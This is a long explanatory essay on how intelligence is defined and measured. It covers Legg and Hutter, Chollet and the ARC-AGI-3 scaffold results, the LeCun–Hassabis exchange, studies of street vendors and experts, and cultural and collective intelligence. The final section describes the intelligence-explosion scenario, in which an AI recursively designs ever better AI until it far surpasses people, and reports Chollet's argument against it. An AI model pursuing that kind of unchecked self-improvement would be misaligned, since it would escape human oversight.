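Most human settings include other people, who are hard to describe in a short program. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues objected that environments containing other agents would therefore have almost no weight in a score like Legg and Hutter's. They proposed the Darwin–Wallace distribution, a set of weights modelled on evolution that favours environments where other agents have evolved and where success depends on dealing with them. Nobody could calculate these weights exactly, so they also suggested building tests in stages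 and placing agents that had passed one stage in the environments used to test candidates at the next.

This is closer to the conditions in which people use their intelligence, but it makes the score depend on who else is present. An agent that bargains well with honest partners might do badly among cheats. Hernández-Orallo similarly points out that the result of a match between AI systems is always relative to the other participants. So a tester who replaces Legg and Hutter's weights with these has to choose a population of agents instead of a reference machine. People can discuss that choice without knowing any computer science.

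### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's score depends only on results, so it does not matter how an agent came to be good at something. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that tries to separate a system's intelligence from what its makers put into it. In the words that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Chollet measures it relative to three things:

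- priors, meaning what the system knows before it starts learning
- experience, meaning how much practice it gets
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how different the new problems are from those it has practised on

Suppose two programs end up equally good at a game, one after 100 rounds of practice and the other after 10,000. If they began with the same knowledge, the program that needed 100 rounds is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its programmers had built in most of the strategy, the other program could be the more intelligent one. The difference between a program's skill and how efficiently it learned that skill resembles Hand's distinction between competence and aptitude.

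Chollet's definition leaves the scope of tasks open, so it does not produce one score for all purposes. He has said that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. His ARC-AGI tests use tasks that require only basic knowledge most people have, such as the idea of an object. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, would count a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it could learn every skill people can, just as efficiently.

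ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

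### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold, the software around an AI model (such as tools, memory and instructions) that lets it act.

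ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

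| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard scaffold but almost none with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already close to 100%. Astra with its own scaffold and no extra reasoning effort easily beat Astra with the standard scaffold at maximum effort.

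OpenAI had complained about the standard scaffold before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly on the benchmark's puzzle games. The news site The Decoder reported that the model's official score was 7.8% and explained that the official scaffold discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair.

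Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a scaffold that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage the humans didn't have. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. It now publishes scores both with and without retained reasoning. Neither is the model's "real" score, because they measure different things.

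The results fit several of the accounts of Notto and his notebook. Astra may always have had the ability while the standard scaffold hid it, or the ability may belong to Astra together with its scaffold. ARC Prize in effect counts retained reasoning as part of the model, since it uses the Provider Adapter results to compare Astra with people. But it also tried a third scaffold that let Astra write and run its own programs, and described those results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", because the human players had no such tools. This distinction is sensible for comparing models with people, but it does not settle whether the ability belongs to Astra alone or to Astra with its scaffold.

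With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could finish the games. By this standard, Astra learns new games more efficiently than most people.

However, counting actions applies only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience a player needs during the game but leaves out what the player learned beforehand, and Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of material. Unfamiliar games reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the earlier training may include much that helps with games in general. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

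*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter in the latest results, from 4 December. The winner of a separate competition for systems that run offline scored 72.56%. That competition also limits entrants' computing power, so the difference in scores does not show that general-purpose models are better at these games than purpose-built ones.

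### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember and search through enough possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

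Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought people's invention of chess was more remarkable than their imperfect play.

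LeCun's chess example shows that human skill is limited, but generality depends on the range of tasks someone can do. Someone who is mediocre at a thousand tasks is more general than a machine that is perfect at one. LeCun needs examples of tasks that people can barely learn or cannot learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, give echolocation as an example, which some animals do far better than people.

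Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is also weak. An old home computer could run any program too if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Legg and Hutter had already noted that an agent might need little intelligence to solve a problem in the very long run, since it could try a vast number of solutions. The invention of chess is better evidence for Hassabis, because it shows what people can do with the brains they have.

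### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing AGI as the goal of AI research with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his word "general" and to using human intelligence as the benchmark.

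Speed of learning is easier to measure than universal intelligence, but it does not produce a single ranking either. One system might learn languages faster and another might learn to use tools faster, so a tester would still have to decide how much each task counts. Speed alone also favours systems that already know something similar, a problem Chollet's adjustment for priors and experience is meant to solve.

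The definition covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it would affect which systems count as SAI. If a system could learn everything except how to compose music for whales, people would have to decide whether such music was useful before they could say whether the system met the definition.

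Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will beat broad ones, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is good evidence that specialisation can work, but general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have since done well in very different areas. The prediction also fits poorly with the definition of SAI, since a system that can learn any human task is general in an important sense, even if each copy then specialises.

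In January 2026, LeCun also objected that today's language models cannot build a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). GPT-6 Astra's results count against this as a general claim, because the model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation and used them to plan its moves. But LeCun's main concern is the physical world, which is much messier than a turn-based game.

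### Which disagreements are about words?

One way to find out is to drop the word "general" and see what the two sides still disagree about.

| Question | LeCun and his co-authors | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Can a system with limited resources be equally good at everything? | No | No |
| Could a brain with unlimited time, memory and data learn anything computable? | Doubtful, and beside the point | Yes |
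| Is the range of things people can learn wide enough to call "general"? | No | Yes |
| Should AI developers build specialists rather than one broad system? | Yes | Some specialisation is unavoidable |

The third question is mostly about wording, since both sides agree that people can learn an impressive variety of things. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that LeCun had earlier called AGI "kind of a misnomer". Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. A system that met the definition of SAI could learn to match people at all of them, so the two men want AI systems to have much the same range, whatever they call it. The question about brains is factual but has little practical importance, because nobody has unlimited time. The question about specialists matters most, and researchers can investigate it by building both kinds of system.

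None of these answers requires a context-relative account. LeCun rejects the assumption that intelligence is general, but Barack and Jaegle also reject the assumptions that it belongs to individuals and that one scale can measure it. A specialized skill can still belong entirely to the system that has it. For example, Deep Blue could play only chess, but it would have played just as well in another building. Measuring SAI by speed of learning also treats intelligence as a property of the system, and it puts every system on one scale.

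Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to a context-relative account when they leave utility undefined. If each society decides which tasks are useful, the same system might count as an SAI in one society and not in another. The label would then be relative to a judge, as in Curry's account, but the system would learn any given task just as quickly in both societies.

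## Does skill carry over between settings? Evidence from people

Barack and Jaegle agree with defenders of g that only evidence can show how well performance in one setting predicts performance in another, but they expect different results. If people have a general ability, those who do best in one setting should tend to do best in others, even in settings that look quite different. If Barack and Jaegle are right, this should happen only where the settings share the relevant parts, so people's rankings should often reverse from one setting to another. Sternberg's claim that person, task and situation interact suggests a similar result. Curry's account makes no prediction, because it is about which skills people call intelligent.

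A skill can fail to carry over even when people keep the same ranking. Suppose ten children each score 40 points lower in arithmetic on paper than at a market stall. Their skill has carried over badly, but their ranking is unchanged, as a believer in g would expect. Most research on transfer compares groups' average scores, so it provides more evidence about learned skills than about general ability.

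### Street vendors in Brazil

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) describes a study of young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. Interviewers posed as customers and asked the children what purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewers gave them a formal test with the same kinds of numbers and operations. The children solved 98.2% of the 63 problems in the street. On the formal test, they solved 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the problems written as plain arithmetic.

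In the street the children worked in their heads, often by adding the same price repeatedly. On the formal test they tried to follow school routines and confused the steps for adding with those for multiplying. The children always took the formal test second, so any benefit from practice should have narrowed the gap.

However, the study included only five children, aged 9 to 15, and one of them had a single year of schooling and had probably never learned multiplication in class. Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), about children who sold sweets, reports more transfer. Sellers who went to school used their street mathematics on school problems and made limited use of school mathematics at work.

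When a skill fails to carry over, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **No shared ability.** The child has learned a way of working out prices that is no use for written sums.
- **Masked ability.** The child could do the sums, but the unfamiliar materials get in the way.
- **Low motivation.** The child could do the sums but sees no reason to try, whereas a mistake at the stall costs money.

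The results from Recife fit all three.

### Working children and schoolchildren in India

Banerjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling. They tested both groups on market problems and school problems, so they could look for transfer in both directions. The results from Delhi were:

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
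|---|---|---|
| Sales at a market (a pretend market for the schoolchildren) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Sales that an interviewer described, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper | 36% | 1% |
| Spoken sums with bare numbers | 64% | 78% |
| Spoken sums with the same numbers in a concrete story | 72% | 73% |

The schoolchildren could do market arithmetic if they had paper and plenty of time, and they then did better than the working children on the described sales. The 1% comes from a problem they had to solve in their heads, about how much of 200 rupees was left after buying peas and tomatoes. In a later pretend market with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change.

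So which group did better depended on the tools as well as the subject. Barack and Jaegle could say that the schoolchildren's skill belonged to a system that included the paper. But paper is easy to carry, and a shopkeeper who hired one of these children could provide some. The time limit would be a bigger obstacle, because the schoolchildren's written methods were very slow. Some children worked out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s or by counting tally marks.

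The largest gaps in the table overstate the effect of the setting. Selling vegetables mainly requires multiplication, addition and subtraction, so the working children may have had little practice at division. The researchers also accepted market prices that children rounded by up to five rupees, as is usual in Indian markets. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers use it all day. Only 51% of the working children in Delhi passed the written subtraction test, although nearly all could work out change.

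The comparison in the last two rows is even fairer, because the researchers decided at random which version of each sum a child heard. The working children scored 8 points higher with the story than with bare numbers, while the schoolchildren scored 5 points lower. The setting therefore affected the two groups in opposite directions, but it did not reverse their ranks. The schoolchildren led on bare numbers, and the groups were about level on the stories.

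### Testing the explanations

To find out whether the working children had memorised their prices, the researchers sent undercover buyers to ask for unusual amounts, such as 800 grams of potatoes and 1.4 kilograms of onions. They also described sales that were less and less like the child's own work. In Delhi, 96% of the children were right about their own goods at the usual price and 88% at a new price. Accuracy fell to 69% when the sale included a second item and 61% when it involved two items and an unfamiliar way of pricing. The children could do more than recall memorised answers, but they made more mistakes as the problems became longer and less familiar.

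Low motivation explains little of the gap. The researchers offered a random subset of the working children 10 rupees for each correct answer, on top of the 200 rupees everyone received for taking part. This made no detectable difference, and neither did offering schoolchildren tokens they could exchange for gifts. The bonuses were small, but the working children did well on sales that were only described to them, where they had no customer to lose, so they were evidently willing to think hard for an interviewer.

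Banerjee and colleagues also tried to put the working children at ease, by encouraging them or by starting with market problems. The children reported slightly less stress but did no better at subtraction. The results rule out an improvement of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). But this is a weak test of whether severe anxiety affects performance, because the encouragement and market problems reduced stress by at most about a third of a standard deviation.

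Masking is harder to rule out. The working children used pen and paper more often as problems became less familiar: 4% did so for sales of their own goods, compared with 58% for bare sums. Banerjee and colleagues think the abstract format led these children to use school methods they had never mastered, when their own methods would have worked better. Many of them could, for example, work out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43.

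Suggesting that the children imagine a bare sum as a market problem lowered their accuracy by 2 points, and suggesting that they round the numbers raised it by 1 point. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. A hint should have helped if the children had only failed to notice that their market methods applied, so this is good evidence against the simplest kind of masking. It doesn't show that they would have needed to learn school arithmetic from scratch, since they might have caught up with a few hours of practice.

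The researchers could not randomly assign children to work in markets. The schoolchildren in the first Delhi sample had completed about one more grade on average than the market children, and the groups differed in other ways. The averages also can't show whether the children who calculated best at the market also did best on paper, so they don't test the main prediction of g theory. The study provides good evidence that arithmetic skill depends on how people learned it, but much weaker evidence about general ability.

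### Experts at the racetrack

Studies of experts compare individuals more directly. Handicappers try to predict the winner of a horse race from information such as the horses' past results. Ceci and Liker (1986) argued in *A Day at the Races* that regular racegoers combine many pieces of information in extremely complex ways, some of them despite low IQ scores. The 14 experts had an average IQ of 100.8, and the 16 non-experts averaged 99.3. If this kind of reasoning depended heavily on g, the experts should have scored much higher.

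*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes a reanalysis by Douglas Detterman and Kathryn Spry of data on horse-race handicapping. IQ correlated .35 with success at picking the top horse among experts and −.25 among non-experts. The result casts doubt on the claim that IQ is irrelevant to handicapping, at least for experts.

But the groups are too small to support either side. With 14 people, a correlation of .35 is compatible with a true value from about −.22 to .74, and with 16 people, a correlation of −.25 is compatible with a true value from about −.66 to .28. The comparison of average IQs is almost as imprecise. If IQs varied as much in these groups as in the general population, the experts' true average could be anywhere from about 9 points below the non-experts' to about 12 points above it.

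Research on experts may also suffer from range restriction because it leaves out much of the population, an objection described in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*. If people with low IQ scores tend to give up chess early, for example, IQ will appear to matter less among those who remain.

Results from board games are mixed. In two small studies, elite players of Baduk, the Korean name for Go, had an average IQ of about 93, roughly eight points below the comparison groups, and about a year less education. In a much larger study of 263 Go players, scores on abstract reasoning tests correlated .27 with the ability to choose good moves, but hardly at all with the players' official ranks. Across 19 studies of chess, various mental abilities correlated .22 with skill on average. Tests that use knowledge of the game usually predict skill much better. These findings suggest that general ability helps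 somewhat, but that people can become experts without an unusually high IQ.

In *A day at the stock market*, a follow-up to the racetrack study, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn tested whether the experts could use their reasoning elsewhere. They report that knowledge from the racetrack did not carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities. The masking explanation predicts this result, which differs from the result of the hints in India. One possible reason for the difference is that racegoers who already combine many variables can apply that method to share prices, while children who calculate prices in small steps may not have a method for every written sum.

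In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Ceci (2000) later accepted that measures of general intelligence can be very useful for choosing among many applicants, but thought it was still unclear what they measure.

### Herbal medicine in Usenge

People may also know things that ordinary tests don't measure. In the Usenge study, which Curry uses to show that communities value different skills, researchers asked 85 children aged 12 to 15 to identify herbal medicines and say where each comes from, what it treats and how much to take. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, reports that children in these villages used such knowledge about once a week to treat themselves or others.

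The original report, *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001), found no positive link between this knowledge and academic tests, even after controlling for the families' socioeconomic status. Sternberg and his colleagues attribute the negative correlation with vocabulary to the limited time children have for learning, an explanation much like one a defender of g might give.

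Sternberg also draws the broader conclusion that the general factor might reflect schooling as much as the structure of the mind. Western schools teach many subjects at once, so children who do well there get better at many of the things that IQ tests measure, whereas an apprentice learns one trade in depth. Schooling could explain part of the correlation between tests, but probably not all of it, since rats also show a general factor.

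The study is also weak evidence against g. With 85 children, a true correlation of .2 could easily look like none. More importantly, defenders of g predict that cleverer children will learn more from the same experience, but these children had not had equal opportunities to learn about remedies. The study shows that a school-style test can miss valuable knowledge, but not whether the children who knew many remedies would also have learned quickly at school.

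### Do unfamiliar tests hide ability?

Sternberg and his colleagues tested masking more directly in Tanzania. They gave 358 young schoolchildren three kinds of reasoning test, including a version of Twenty Questions. After five to ten minutes of instruction on each test, the children took it again. Their scores rose more than those of a comparison group of 100 who received no instruction.

The children's ranking also changed. Without instruction, first and second scores correlated at about .8, so the first predicted about 64% of the variation in the second. With instruction, the correlation was only about .3, or 9% of the variation. The second scores predicted performance on other mental tests better than the first scores did, which suggests that they were the better measure and that the brief lessons hadn't simply made them more erratic.

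If ten minutes of help can change the ranking this much, the original test was partly measuring how familiar the children were with tests. This supports the masking explanation. It also fits the idea that the ability belongs to the child, because the lesson was meant to remove an obstacle to showing it. Serpell's experiment with wire, paper and clay supports a similar conclusion, since the gaps between Zambian and English children disappeared with a material that suited both groups.

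Unfamiliarity may also affect tests of basic mental processes. Psychologists use "executive function" for abilities such as controlling attention, holding information in mind and switching between rules. In a typical test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to switch to sorting by shape. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, compared children in Britain with children in rural communities with little or no formal schooling. They found large differences on standard tasks and argued that these tasks partly measure skills children develop in societies with universal schooling.

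This is a problem for anyone who treats such tests as a direct measure of universal mental processes. It matters for process overlap theory, for example, which attributes the correlations behind g to executive processes that many tasks require. A child who sorts cards badly may still be good at watching several animals and changing plans when one wanders off. Researchers cannot tell from comparing scores between communities whether children without schooling have less control over their attention or less experience of following arbitrary rules. They would need tasks that require the same control but use materials each group knows well.

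### Schooling and the rise in IQ scores

Measuring how much schooling raises IQ is hard because children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies that address this problem. Some controlled for earlier test scores. Others used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. The results suggest that an extra year of education raises IQ by a few points, with gains on all the broad types of ability the studies examined.

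These gains show that experience in one setting can improve performance on a wide range of tests. They also make it risky to attribute IQ differences between people with different amounts of schooling to natural ability. But classrooms and IQ tests have a lot in common, including questions on paper and problems with no practical purpose. Higher scores after more schooling are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than equal gains at the market would be.

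Average IQ scores also rose during the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. Sternberg puts the rise at about nine points per generation. Gains were especially large on tests of abstract reasoning, and he takes this as evidence that these tests measure a kind of acquired expertise, because genes could not have changed so quickly.

At nine points per generation, an average person from two generations ago would score about 82 by today's standards, lower than roughly 88% of people now. It is hard to believe that most people's grandparents were that much worse at solving the problems of their own lives. Curry concludes that having a higher IQ than your grandparents doesn't make you smarter overall, because they developed their intelligence for different problems.

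In some European countries the rise in IQ scores has since reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers in Norway and found both the rise and the fall within families. A shift in how many children different families have cannot explain differences between brothers, so something in their surroundings must have changed. This fits Flynn's view that IQ trends follow changes in the problems people practise, though it does not show which changes were responsible.

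The Flynn effect is a good reason not to assume that an IQ score represents the same amount of intelligence in every period. It is weaker evidence against g as an explanation of differences between people, because each generation can outscore the last while people of the same age keep the same rank order, much as average height can rise without changing who is tallest.

### Can training improve the mind in general?

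Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working memory training. The training seemed to produce small or moderate benefits for other mental skills or for schoolwork, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments.

A good study has an active control group, which spends the same amount of time on another interesting activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether children improved because of the training or because they enjoyed the attention or expected to do better. When the benefits are smaller in studies with an active control group, much of the apparent transfer probably came from attention and expectations, not from chess or memory exercises.

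Hambrick and colleagues cite another analysis by Sala and colleagues, which found that chess players score higher than other people on mental tests. This may be because people with higher scores are more likely to take up chess, or more likely to win and so keep playing. The evidence that chess training makes people generally cleverer is weak, so these explanations are more plausible.

Many defenders of general ability, or g, expect far transfer to be weak because they think practice improves particular skills and barely changes g. Contextualists also expect it to be weak, because they think skills are tied to the settings where people use them. Weak far transfer is therefore not good evidence against g, although it is sometimes treated that way. The training studies are evidence against a third view, that one kind of mental exercise strengthens the mind for everything else.

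### What experiment would decide?

For a decisive experiment, researchers could recruit several hundred people who cannot do a certain kind of calculation and randomly assign each to learn it in a mock shop, learn it on paper or receive no teaching. They would then test everyone in both settings with the same numbers, tools and time limits. In the unfamiliar setting, they would offer a large reward to people chosen at random, and afterwards let everyone practise with the new format.

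| Explanation of the gap | Effect of a large reward | Effect of practice with the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Low motivation | The gap mostly closes. | It adds little once people are trying. |
| Masked ability | The gap stays. | Trained people catch up much faster than beginners. |
| No shared ability | The gap stays. | Trained people learn about as slowly as beginners. |

The untrained group is essential because everyone improves with practice. If people trained in the mock shop master the written format in ten minutes and untrained people need ten hours, the first group must have learned something in the shop that they can use on paper. If both groups need ten hours, they probably did not. A result in between would mean that part of the skill carried over, which is likely for something as complex as arithmetic.

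The Indian study randomly assigned rewards and hints but could not randomly assign where the children had learned. The Tanzanian study compared instructed and uninstructed groups but did not compare two everyday settings. Neither study measured whether people who have a skill from another setting learn a new format faster than complete beginners.

To test for general ability, the researchers would also have to follow the same people as they learned several unrelated skills, including some unlike schoolwork. They would give everyone the same opportunity to learn, and their tests would be long enough for luck to matter little. If the same people learned fastest in the shop, on paper and in the woods, that would be strong evidence for a general ability, even if nothing learned in one place helped in the others. If the fastest learners were different each time, the correlations between ordinary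 mental tests would probably depend heavily on how similar those tests and their settings are.

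## Does problem-solving ability belong to individuals or to groups?

The street vendors and schoolchildren in the studies of transfer had all learned from other people what numbers are and how to add them. Some researchers conclude that problem-solving ability belongs mainly to communities. In its strong form, the claim is that most of what people can do comes from the culture they inherit and from a division of labour in which each person needs to know only a small part of that culture. Barack and Jaegle's agent-in-context includes tools and streets as well as the agent, and the social claim adds other people, including earlier generations.

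### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask how humans came to live in almost every habitat on land. They argue that although people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Cosmides, Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker, by contrast, think that humans, unlike other animals, evolved an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them work out causes and invent what they need.

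Their best-known evidence is the fate of lost explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat".

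The Netsilik way of life depended on many details that a newcomer would not guess. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found its breathing hole, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow and placed a bit of down over the remaining gap, where it would move when the seal came up. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island, where the Netsilik lived, in 1903–04. He asked them to teach him how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

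Communities can also lose this knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but did not know how to make them. They went without for about 40 years, while their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island brought these tools back.

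These cases show that clever people can die for lack of local knowledge, which is very hard to rediscover. But they compare people who have that knowledge with people who lack it, so they do not show that individual ability is unimportant. A cleverer person might still learn it faster. Franklin's crew may also have died partly because they were a large party, perhaps weakened by lead poisoning, in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups.

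It is also unclear whether a skill belongs to a group just because it came from the group. Amundsen later used what he had learned from the Netsilik when he raced to the South Pole, far from any of them. The Polar Inuit lost the ability to build kayaks because the individuals who knew how died.

### How a group can solve a problem that nobody understands

Boyd and colleagues point out that in simple evolutionary models, copying does not make a population better off, even though learning from others usually takes less effort than finding things out. Suppose that knowing the right hunting technique is worth 10 points and the effort of working it out takes away 4, so people who learn for themselves gain 6. While copying is rare, copiers gain almost 10, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and the more people copy, the more often they pick up an outdated technique. Copying keeps spreading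 until copiers get the right technique only 60% of the time. They then gain 6 on average as well, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

Copying therefore helps a population only if it leads to better techniques. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen. People can trust their own judgment when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can start from a technique that already works and make small improvements. And they can copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing why that person succeeds. For example, an archer whose uncle has a better bow can copy its thickness, its taper and the way his uncle ties on the sinew, without knowing that only the sinew makes a difference.

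Over generations, this can produce good solutions that no member of the community understands. In Fiji, for example, food taboos stop pregnant women from eating certain fish that may contain toxins. The women follow the same taboos but explain them in quite different ways, and they learn the taboos mainly from women with high prestige.

This is better evidence for the social claim than the explorers' case, because the solution does not seem to have come from any one person's reasoning. But it is doubtful that the process counts as intelligence. Natural selection also produces good designs that nobody understands, and few people call it intelligent. Ryle's standard requires someone to notice and correct mistakes, which the women who follow a taboo need not do.

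### Are children just cleverer apes?

If human success depends on learning from others, humans should be especially good at social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving the physical world, but better than both ape species on social problems, such as learning by imitation and reading intentions. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children would have been ahead by a similar amount on every type of task. Tomasello also worked on the original study.

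The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) objected that the experimenters spoke to the children during the tests, which may have given the children help that the apes could not use. The experimenters were also human, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species. Both problems most affect the social tasks, the ones on which the children did better.

The children's age also makes the result harder to interpret. Adults are far better than two-year-olds at physical problems, but their brains have grown more and they have been taught more, so either could explain their advantage. In any case, the study compares species, while g is about differences between people. Humans could owe their lead over chimpanzees to social learning and still differ from one another in a general ability.

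### Do groups have a general ability of their own?

Psychologists can test groups in the same way as individuals. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers named the underlying factor c, for collective intelligence. c was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members and to the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

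Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled the results of many such studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They also found a general factor, and reported that how well the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This comparison may slightly understate the importance of individual skill where researchers judge teamwork from the same sessions that produce the group's score, since the two are then bound to be closely related.

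Other researchers doubt the factor itself. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed the earlier data in 2017 and concluded that the support for a general factor was weak. One of their concerns was that some groups had made little effort, since a few groups that do badly at everything for that reason can make scores on unrelated tasks appear to correlate.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that groups differ in general ability, but in the experiments they reported in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), the members' IQs accounted for most of the differences between groups. Equal turn-taking had no detectable effect.

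So estimates of how well members' ability predicts the group's range from "weakly" to "almost completely". The pooled analysis had much more data than Bates and Gupta, which makes a modest relationship more likely. But even a modest correlation can reflect a large effect, because averages vary less than individuals do. Suppose a person's result is the sum of their IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and other influences that vary just as much. IQ then correlates .71 with individual results. If people are then put into random groups of three, and each group's result is its average IQ plus other influences that vary as much as before, average IQ has a standard deviation of only 8.7. Its correlation with the groups' results is .50, although each extra point of average IQ still adds one point to the result.

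A collective factor, c, would be evidence against the assumption that intelligence belongs to individuals, but not against the assumption that it is general. A group with a high c does well at both puzzles and negotiations, much as a person with a high g is supposed to. Researchers could test whether c belongs to the group by repeatedly moving the same people between randomly chosen groups. If some people raised the results of every group they joined, at least part of the group's ability would belong to those individuals.

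### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

In 2017, two years before he proposed his definition of intelligence, Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion would begin with an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. That AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. Chollet argued that this idea treats intelligence as something inside a single brain, when it depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation.

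He gave several reasons. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. People with extremely high IQs do not have correspondingly extreme power over the world. Most human problem-solving relies on books, computers and institutions. He concluded that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then be able to build a better one alone, just as no single person can.

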